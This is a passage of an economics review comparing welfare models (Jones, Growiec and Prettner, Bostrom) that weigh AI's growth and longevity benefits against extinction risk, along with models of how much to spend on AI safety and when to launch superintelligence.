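p* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives)

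In this model, births add people to the welfare sum and deaths remove them, so the effective discount rate is ρ minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Jones sets ρ minus the birth rate at 1% and mortality at 1%, which makes 2% together. With v still at 6, the cutoffs are:

| γ | AI growth of 10% | AI growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
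|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is half the one-in-seven ceiling, because people would have become richer anyway. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points.

Halving ordinary mortality justifies a far higher risk of extinction, 25%, even if AI adds nothing to growth. It lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of a constant stream of utility from 50 to 67 times its annual amount. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit this gain, because each year in a second century of life is worth as much as a year in the first. Gains of this kind are the main benefit modeled in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

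The mortality result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which Jones acknowledges is a large change. The second is that this gain is impossible without the dangerous AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually double life expectancy too, adopting the AI only makes that gain arrive sooner, and the cutoff falls.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

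Growiec and Prettner ask the same question with more ways for things to go wrong. In each scenario, AI takes over economic decisions, and consumption then grows at 30% a year instead of 1.75%. Extinction can come at the takeover, at a fixed date afterwards, or at random from a hazard that rises with consumption. In the baseline, γ is 1.5 and ρ is 3%. The planner should accept the AI only under these conditions:

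| How extinction comes | Condition for accepting the AI |
|---|---|
| For certain, on a later date | At least 196 years after the takeover |
| As a one-off risk at the takeover | Probability below 0.28% |
| After 50 years, if the AI cannot correct its goals (plus a 0.003% risk at the takeover) | Probability that it cannot correct them below 1.2% |
| From a hazard that rises with consumption towards a limit | Limit below 0.009% a year |
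| From a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, without limit | Never |

The "never" in the last row is a very small number rounded to zero. An approximate solution of the same equation gives a break-even hazard of about 0.004% a year at the start. The cutoffs are still severe, since a 0.28% risk, or one chance in 360, is below nearly all the estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe that Growiec and Prettner collect.

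Growiec and Prettner base γ on studies of individual behaviour, most of which they read as putting it above 1. In an earlier version of the paper, they treated 2 as the realistic value. For ρ they run a grid from 0.2% to 5% and call 3% moderate, without citing a source. Their ρ applies to utility, so 3% is high compared with the median rate of pure time preference, 0.5%, in the survey of discounting experts described earlier.

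The choice matters less than one might expect for a one-off risk. Solving their welfare formula at γ = 1.5 gives a cutoff of 0.08% at a discount rate of 0.2%, and about 0.28% at both 3% and 5%. The discount rate matters more if the danger is delayed. Their sensitivity analysis for an AI that cannot correct its goals gives these break-even probabilities, with growth at 30%:

| γ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
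|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Undefined | Always accept | Always accept | Always accept |
| 1 | 89% | 84% | Always accept | Always accept |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.35% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | Never accept | Never accept | Never accept | Never accept |

At γ = 0.7, utility grows faster than the discount rate shrinks it, so total welfare with AI is infinite. At the lowest discount rate, welfare without AI is infinite too, so the formula cannot compare the two. At γ = 2, the 0.003% risk at the takeover is already more than the planner would accept. Growth affects the cutoff much less than γ does. With γ at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, increasing AI growth from 5% to 40% raises the cutoff from 0.46% to 1.3%.

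### Why the two cutoffs differ

Jones's second model has a cutoff of 10% at γ = 1.5, about 37 times as high as Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%. Their other assumptions cannot explain the gap, because putting their growth rates and discount rate into Jones's formula, with v kept at 6, raises the cutoff to 16%.

The models differ in how they set the value of being alive. Jones chooses ū so that the value of a year of life matches what Americans seem willing to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and this determines the value of life in their model. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With that starting consumption and γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 432 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

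If the 47,000 is today's consumption in dollars, the minimum is $1 a year and a year of life is worth about $20 million, more than the $13.7 million the Department of Transportation assigns to a whole statistical life.

The same step makes their results look more sensitive to γ than they need to be. Jones refits ū whenever he changes γ, so the value of life today stays put. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a higher γ also makes life more valuable. The table separates the two effects for a one-off risk, using their growth and discount rates:

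| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Cutoff with that value | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 lowers the cutoff by a factor of about 7.5 if v is held fixed, and by a factor of around 40,000 if v is calculated from the formula.

One could keep their approach but use a more realistic minimum of $2 a day. Today's consumption is then about 64 times the minimum, a year of life is worth 14 years' consumption, and the baseline cutoff is 7.7%, close to Jones's range. This change affects only the level of consumption at which utility is zero.

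In Jones's method, with γ = 2 and v = 6, utility falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that those people would be better off dead, though many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. At γ = 3 the threshold is about $11,000. A formula with one curvature parameter and one constant cannot match both what Americans pay for safety and the fact that poor people value their lives.

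For a decision about AI, Jones's compromise seems the better of the two, because it directly uses the value of life for people at today's average consumption, and neither model includes the utility of the very poor. But neither 16% nor 0.28% should be given much weight as an exact figure. In both models, a planner with γ clearly above 1 would refuse a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction if faster growth were the only benefit.

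### What the planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner also suppose that nobody can stop AI, and ask how much of its consumption humanity would give up to make it safe. They calculate this only for γ = 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. To remove a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and a 1% chance of a delayed disaster, the planner would give up between 12% and 98%, depending on growth and the discount rate.

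These shares are less extreme than they sound, because the planner gives them up in an economy that grows at 30% a year. At that rate, consumption recovers from an 87.5% cut in about seven years. The planner is comparing a world that gets very rich safely with one that gets there slightly sooner but has a 10% chance of extinction first.

Growiec and Prettner compare their result with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and conclude that the shortfall is colossal. Their result is the most that complete safety would be worth. It doesn't show how much risk a given budget would remove, which is the question Jones's spending model addresses.

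### Discounting and slower development

The discount rate drops out of Jones's first model, which is unusual for a model of human extinction. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, shows that this result holds much more widely. Suppose a technology multiplies everyone's utility by k at every future date, and humanity survives its arrival with probability s. Expected welfare changes by a factor of s·k, so the gamble breaks even at s = 1/k. This break-even point is the same under any pattern of discounting, population change or later extinction risk, provided the technology does not alter that pattern. People who discount at 0% and 5% can therefore agree on whether to take the gamble, as long as total welfare is finite at both rates.

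Ord also points out that the question compares a risky AI with no AI ever, while most people who worry about extinction want to develop AI more slowly and carefully. This matters in Jones's base case, where forty years of growth raises yearly utility from 6 to 10 under log utility, but a 33% chance of extinction reduces the expected value to 6.7, only a little better than 6. If waiting would lower the risk to 30%, the planner should be willing to wait up to 18 years at a discount rate of 2%, or seven years at 5%. The discount rate matters again because a delay postpones the benefits, but even at 5% a small reduction in risk justifies a long wait.

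### Counting future people

In the LessWrong thread *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, one commenter raised another objection to the working paper, arguing that the model ignores future and digital people and so understates the loss from extinction. This is only partly right. The first model already counts a constant population forever, and a larger future population would multiply both sides of the comparison equally, so future people change the answer only if the AI changes how many there are.

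If it does, counting them can favour the gamble. Jones tests this by lowering the discount rate, which gives the future much more weight. For infinite consumption at γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change mortality, because extinction now destroys more. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so a constant stream of utility is worth 11 times as much in the world with AI.

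Part of that gain comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also gives a simpler case without this faster growth, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. With no discounting, a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans in this way. The population still ends up twice as large. Growiec and Prettner's main welfare function averages utility over the people alive, so neither longer lives nor more people would raise it.

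The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI change population growth directly. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's version. The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so a fast enough increase would justify near-certain extinction. harsimony therefore tries welfare functions in which each additional person adds less to welfare than the one before. The acceptable risk is then 36% using the logarithm of population and 8% using a more sharply curved function.

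Like Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%, the 36% depends on an arbitrary zero point. The calculation behind the 36% sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive at the start add nothing to welfare and only later population growth counts. Using the actual population would make survival worth more and the acceptable risk much lower.

### Extinction as more than many deaths

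Both of Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could make the cutoffs more cautious. In the first model, an extra penalty for extinction has the same effect as a higher v. If extinction counts as 1.5 times as bad as the loss of the individual lives, v rises from 6 to 9, and the best length of time to run the AI under log utility falls from 40 years to 10. If it counts as twice as bad, the AI should never run.

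Another commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that some people would benefit from AI far more than others. The models give everyone the same consumption, so they cannot represent this. With any curvature above zero, gains that go mainly to the rich add less utility than the same gains shared equally, while the risk of extinction still falls on everyone. Gains to the rich would therefore lower the acceptable risk compared with equal sharing, and gains that went mainly to the poor would raise it.

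## Spending on AI safety: Jones (2025)

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He first calculates that, at the usual official value of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period gives $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP per person.

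That 5% is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to remove it, even at the lowest expert estimates of the risk. But spending can't remove the risk completely, so the right budget also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which Jones's model takes into account.

### The spending choice

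Society spends a share x of GDP on safety in each of T years and consumes the rest. When the T years are over, humanity goes extinct with probability p(x) or survives. (Jones writes δ for this probability and θ for the curvature of utility, γ.) With GDP set to 1, society chooses x to maximize

u(1 − x) + (1 − p(x))·W

where W is the discounted utility of the life that people have left after the danger has passed. Spending lowers the risk along this curve:

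p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀·e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is p₀. Spending can remove only a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety, which gives α = −T·ln(1 − ξ). In his baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable and spending a year's GDP removes half of that, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.75%.

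Society should keep spending until the utility it loses from a little less consumption equals the utility it gains from a little less risk. This is the first-order condition, u′(1 − x) = −p′(x)·W. If V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, the condition becomes

e^(αx) = α·φ·p₀·V·(1 − x)^γ

As x rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so there is at most one solution. If α·φ·p₀·V is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it gains, so the best budget is zero.

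These are all the inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, p₀ | 1% | 0–2% | Guess, set below the medians of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers |
| Share that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% | Guess |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes, ξ | 50% | 0–99% | Guess |
| Value of remaining life | 180 years' consumption | 90–270 | Official $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 per person |
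| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5–20 | Judgement about the pace of AI |
| Curvature of utility, γ | 2 | Fixed | Conventional assumption |
| Discount rate on utility, ρ | 1% a year | Fixed | Assumption |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed | Deliberately cautious choice |

The value of life is the only parameter based on data. Jones reduces it from 180 to 135 years of consumption because a 40-year-old who survives the ten years has 30 years left instead of 40. Discounting lowers it to about 122.

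### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

At these values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for a decade. That budget fails a simple check. Over ten years it costs 1.58 years' GDP, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. A cut of 0.33 percentage points in the risk of losing 122 years' consumption is worth about 0.4 years' consumption, so the spending costs roughly four times what it gains. (The model treats GDP and consumption as equal.)

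The cause is a mismatch of units. Spending lowers risk for all T years, but the equation compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the loss of only one year's consumption. The model omits the short calculation's division by the number of years. Replacing V with V/T in the last equation corrects this. At the baseline, the first dollar spent then returns 42 cents, and the best budget is zero.

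Expressing the first-order condition in dollars shows the same problem. Lashkari does this in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* and finds that the last dollar spent per person should lower the risk by one in 10 million. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, an average of only one in 34 million per dollar.

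The table compares Jones's results with the corrected ones. Jones does not report a result for a 5% risk, but it follows from his equation.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's best share of GDP | Share with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
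| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| Future generations count | 29.5% | 4.9% |

After the correction, safety spending is still worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, with the other inputs at their baseline. That threshold is below the median answers in the survey of AI researchers. But Jones's baseline does not imply that a 1% risk already justifies a large budget for purely selfish reasons.

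Jones's quick lower bound has the same problem. He multiplies the elasticity of risk (the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%) by the risk and the value of life: 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. Measured consistently, that is 1.8% of one year's GDP in total, or 0.18% a year for ten years.

### Ten million simulations

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a model's uncertain inputs at random many times and solves the model for each draw. Jones runs 10 million draws of five inputs (p₀, φ, ξ, the value of life and T), with every value in the ranges above equally likely. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP a year, with a median of 6.4%. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The runs with a budget of zero mostly combine a small risk with ineffective spending.

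With every year's cost counted, the corrected equation gives a budget of zero in roughly 85% of runs and a mean budget of about 0.5% of GDP, using the same draws.

Jones's mean of 8.1% is the average budget of 10 million fully informed societies, each facing a different danger. It should not be read as the budget that a government should choose when it doesn't know the inputs. The climate economists Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that in every run of such an exercise, the imagined policymaker knows the true values and only the modeller is uncertain. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call the method "in essence, an averaged sensitivity analyses".

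A real government has to choose one budget before it learns which of these worlds it is in. A modeller can find that budget by looking for the single share x that gives the highest average welfare across all the draws. In Jones's original equation, that share is about 11%, which is higher than the mean of the optimal shares in each draw. In the corrected version, it is zero, because the first dollar returns only about 52 cents on average. The mean is still 0.5% because informed societies spend when they know it would work well for them and spend nothing otherwise. An uninformed government would pay in both kinds of world.

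The 65.1% is the probability that a budget of 1% is justified only if Jones's ranges describe the real uncertainty, but he chose them to cover a wide set of possibilities. The simulation is more useful as a sensitivity analysis. It shows which combinations of inputs make spending worthwhile, and can help estimate the value of better information.

### How effective is the spending?

Whether to spend anything depends on the product of the risk, the value of life and the two measures of effectiveness, φ and ξ. Halving the share of risk that money can remove therefore has the same effect on that decision as halving the risk itself.

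The range for ξ has a large effect on the results. Jones makes every value from 0 to 99% equally likely, which assumes about an even chance that spending a year's GDP would remove at least half of the removable risk, and only a one-in-ten chance that it would remove less than a tenth. Someone with no evidence could just as reasonably treat 1%, 10% and 100% as equally plausible, which would put far more weight on low values. In Jones's original equation, drawing ξ from 0 to 10% would raise the share of runs with no spending from a third to more than 90%. Shrinking the range for the risk tenfold instead would raise the share to a little over 80%.

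Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package to lower an American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, while the first $400 billion in Jones's baseline lowers it by less than 0.005 points. Their package is therefore about 12 times as effective per dollar. This difference is more than enough to change the corrected result from no spending to substantial spending. However, very little of their package goes to AI, and their 0.055-point estimate is a judgement.

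Jones's curve may also understate the benefit of small budgets. Jones infers the effect of the first billion dollars from the effect of about $30 trillion, a sum that nobody could spend on AI safety in a year. If the first few billion paid for the most promising research and the rest achieved little, a modest budget could be well worth it even though a huge one would not. Evidence from actual safety programmes would help to settle this, and Jones listed the lack of such evidence among his open questions at a July 2025 meeting.

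### Counting future generations

The baseline counts only people already alive. To include later generations, Jones adds the welfare of a future population as large as today's. He values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. This raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the mean across the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%. The share of runs with no spending falls to 15%.

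With one future generation included, spending is still worthwhile after the correction. The baseline budget is 4.9% of GDP a year, and across the random draws the first dollar returns about $2. Spending also remains worthwhile when the risk is drawn from 0 to 10% instead of 0 to 2%. That change raises the mean budget to 20.7% in Jones's version, and the first dollar returns about $2.60 in the corrected version. At a risk of 1%, the case for spending depends on concern for future people or on more effective spending than Jones assumes, although he presents that concern as an addition to a case that already succeeds without it.

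### What the pandemic shows

Jones supports his large numbers with a comparison to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. In response, people and governments cut back economic activity, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the danger from AI is at least as large.

Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Since the loss lasted about a year, spending 4% of GDP on AI safety every year for a decade would be a sacrifice ten times as large. The 0.3% also counts people who died despite the restrictions. A comparison with AI spending would instead need the number of deaths the restrictions prevented, since that was their benefit.

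The 4% loss also reflected more than a choice to give up output for safety. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020) found few deaths and small economic losses in places such as South Korea, Norway and Kentucky, but many deaths and large losses in places such as New York City, Madrid and the United Kingdom. Luck and the quality of policy both seem to have mattered. Because a country can lose both more output and more lives, the size of its economic loss is a poor measure of how much safety it gained in return.

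Jones has also estimated the value of avoiding the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) calculated that society would give up as much as 28% of one year's consumption to avoid a death rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid one of 0.81%. These figures are again for removing the whole danger. They support the claim that people would pay a lot for safety, but they don't show that safety could be bought at that price.

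### Objections and revisions

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside the elasticity of 0.01 when he discussed the paper. He praised the paper's boldness but thought the pandemic was a poor comparison for AI, because COVID-19 was clearly linked to deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined. He suggested also comparing AI with climate change. The dangers of climate change are more predictable than AI's, and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP addressing them.

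He also questioned whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI, for instance by slowing them down. Their main downside would then be lost benefits from AI, which Jones's budget leaves out. In slides from August 2025, Jones includes slowing down and focusing on narrow uses, such as medical research, among possible ways to reduce risk. But the model represents every measure as money taken from consumption, with no effect on growth.

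Lashkari also questioned the survey of AI researchers, noting that people tend to misjudge small probabilities and that the wording of a question can shift the answers. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. These doubts about the survey matter less for Jones's baseline, which uses a risk of only 1%, than for the corrected model, where selfish spending is justified only if the risk exceeds 2.4%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the risk estimate, which is that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without examining whether it would have an incentive to do so.

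Lashkari also suggested that society might want to prepare for the worst plausible probabilities instead of averaging over them. Whether that means spending more depends on what is uncertain. If the worst plausible case is a high risk that money cannot reduce, the best budget for that case is zero. He also noted that society chooses only once in the model, whereas in practice it would learn about the danger as AI spread and could adjust its spending.

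Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that official values of life describe what governments will pay to prevent extinction. As a test, she roughly estimates that $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 12 in a million over ten years. Across 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Her estimate treats an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as if it could kill every American. Counting only asteroids that could end civilization raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official value.

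People may value survival highly even when spending is low. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that each country may leave the cost to others because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. Countries have an even stronger reason to leave AI safety to others, since a country that restrains its own developers gives up income while its rivals share the safety. Jones's model avoids this problem by having one decision-maker bear all the costs and receive all the benefits.

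In the January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP a year "is optimal" in most of the scenarios. By March he had softened this to say that such spending "can be justified", and he kept that phrase in the published chapter. He also changed the inputs to the quick lower bound. For the July meeting he raised the elasticity from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowered the risk from 1% to 0.1%, which left the answer at 1.8%. In August he returned to the original pair. His willingness to use either pair suggests that he meant them as illustrations.

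In August, Jones closed with the smaller claim that spending one third of 1% of GDP on AI safety, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he again put the figure at 1% or more, but said he couldn't give an exact number, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner describe spending on AI safety and alignment research as close to zero percent of global GDP.

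We can check whether spending $100 billion a year is worthwhile without using Jones's curve. Over ten years, the cost is about $2,900 per American. At Jones's discounted value of life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by a little over 0.04 percentage points, or about 4% of a 1% risk. His baseline curve gives roughly a quarter of that reduction, while Shulman and Thornley expect more than the break-even reduction from less than half the money.

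## When to launch superintelligence: Bostrom (2026)

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it might cure ageing or might kill everyone. He treats the launch date as a choice, whereas Jones's spending model takes the arrival date of dangerous AI as fixed. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who has to decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

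Bostrom counts only the welfare of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what is done today, so the loss from extinction includes every future generation. Bostrom counts only the loss to living people, which is the rest of their lives, and most of those lives would end within a few decades anyway.

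Bostrom measures welfare in quality-adjusted life-years, a unit from health economics that counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. In his version, a year of life today counts as 1, and a year after a successful launch can count as more. He does not use consumption or the value of a statistical life.

### Now or never

Suppose first that society must launch today or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 years if they survive the launch, which kills everyone with probability p. Launching raises life expectancy if

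(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. That rate comes from data, but Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could give it to everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

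### Why discounting favours caution here

In the small model at the start, a higher discount rate weakened the case for regulation because the catastrophe lay in the future. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes on launch day and the extra years of life come decades later, so a higher discount rate shrinks the benefit but barely changes the harm.

Suppose everyone has exactly 40 years left without a launch, and life after launch is equally good and long enough to treat as endless. At a discount rate of ρ, the 40 years are worth (1 − e^(−40ρ))/ρ and the endless life 1/ρ. The acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the first to the second, which is e^(−40ρ).

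Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which also gives an average of 40 years. That makes his limits higher:

| Discount rate | Acceptable risk if everyone has exactly 40 years left | Acceptable risk at Bostrom's constant death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 69% |
| 3% | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |

With a constant death rate, many people die early and a few live very long. Discounting removes most of the value of those few long lives, so people have less to lose by launching. In both columns, a 3% discount rate turns a gamble that looked acceptable at almost any odds into one a planner would refuse at even odds. These rates apply to life-years, so they correspond to pure time preference. By the standards of the survey of discounting experts, 3% is high.

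### How long to wait

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, which Ord had found missing from the choice between risky AI and no AI. He assumes that the risk falls at a constant proportional rate, r. The annual death rate is m₀ (2.5%) before launch and m₁ (0.07%) afterwards.

Suppose that society puts off the launch by a year. Everyone gets one more ordinary year, and the chance of a successful launch rises by r·p. On the other side, a share m₀ of the population dies before the launch, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a long life. Counting everything in long lives of 1/m₁ years, the gain and the loss are equal when

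m₁ + r·p = m₀(1 − p)

With discounting included, the risk at which society should stop waiting and launch is

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year and ρ is zero, p* is 19%. Society should launch at once if the risk is already below that. If the risk starts at 50%, society should wait 9.4 years and then launch, with roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

The longest waits come at slow but steady rates of safety progress. For a risk that starts at 95%, the best wait is zero with no progress, 17 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, 15.5 years at 10% and about five years at 50%. With almost no progress, waiting achieves little. With very fast progress, the job is soon done. (The paper's table gives 14.3 years for the 1% case, but its formula gives 31.4, as a commenter on the online version pointed out.)

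The waits barely change if the long life lasts forever rather than 1,400 years, which raises p* only from 18.6% to 19.2%. They change much more if superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and extends the average remaining life only to 60 years. The best wait then doubles to about 19 years for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and rises from eight months to 11 years for a 20% risk.

### Adding quality and risk aversion

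The next table adds Bostrom's other parameters one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The columns give the starting risk and how fast it falls.

| Model | 20%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 1% a year | 50%, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 3.9 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 3.9 years |
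| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing value of life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices matter little when safety improves quickly. But if it improves by only 1% a year, the best delay before launch changes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on the discount rate and quality ratio that Bostrom assumes.

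Better life after launch shortens the optimal wait, but only up to a point. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, making that life ten times as good reduces the wait from 6.7 years to 4.1, and making it infinitely good reduces it only to 3.6. Some delay is still worthwhile because it improves the odds of surviving to enjoy that life.

The quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after launch is no better than life today, raising ρ from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the same wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because each year of delay immediately deprives people of a better year, and impatient people give that loss the most weight. At a quality ratio of two, the reversal happens only if the risk falls by more than about 2.4% a year. In the now-or-never choice, a higher discount rate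 always favours caution.

In the last row, life-years have diminishing returns, as consumption does, so the thousandth year adds less than the fiftieth. Bostrom sets the curvature, γ, at 0.26, within a range of 0.15 to 0.35 that he takes from studies in health economics. This γ applies to length of life, so it isn't comparable with the values of 1 to 3 in Jones's models. It is the best-supported of the added parameters, but it implies a surprising taste for risk. Ignoring discounting, someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double the rest of their life. Bostrom doubts that many people would take that bet at a 50% risk of death, and few seem likely to take it at 40%.

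### The death rate behind the dates

Bostrom's constant death rate affects the launch dates more than it affects the now-or-never limit. The harm from waiting a year is the number of people who die during that year. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. His model uses 2.5%, more than three times as many, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Most people die late in life, so far fewer would die during a short wait than the model assumes.

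Using 0.75% in the formula that counts only life-years, with risk falling by 10% a year, lowers p* from 19% to 6%. The best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 for a starting risk of 50%. These waits would be a few years shorter if the formula accounted for the people now alive dying at higher rates as they age. The correction matters less with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, but it still lengthens the wait for a 50% starting risk from 6.7 years to 11. The short delays in much of the paper therefore depend considerably on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during the wait.

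### A pause once the system exists

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Across the eight scenarios and seven levels of starting risk he considers, the best pause is often a few months or a little over a year.

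The best pause lengths come almost directly from the assumed phases of safety progress. In 32 of the 44 cases where some pause is best, the pause ends exactly when a slower phase begins. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst of progress, since researchers could test the real system and use its abilities in their work. But no one has measured how large the burst would be or how long it would last, so the tables support pausing while safety is improving quickly better than they support pausing for a specific number of months.

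The same assumption leads to his advice to move fast first and slow down at the end. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20%, and the risk falls by only 5% a year until the system exists. If society could speed up development, it should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. It would give up five years of slow safety progress to reach sooner the faster progress expected once the system exists. Speeding up would be a mistake if safety progress turned out to be slow after that point too.

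Bostrom adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Testing raises expected welfare in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%. In one scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1, and in another it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let the planner launch early.

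### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs between people. If only life-years count, and the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People who are ill or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

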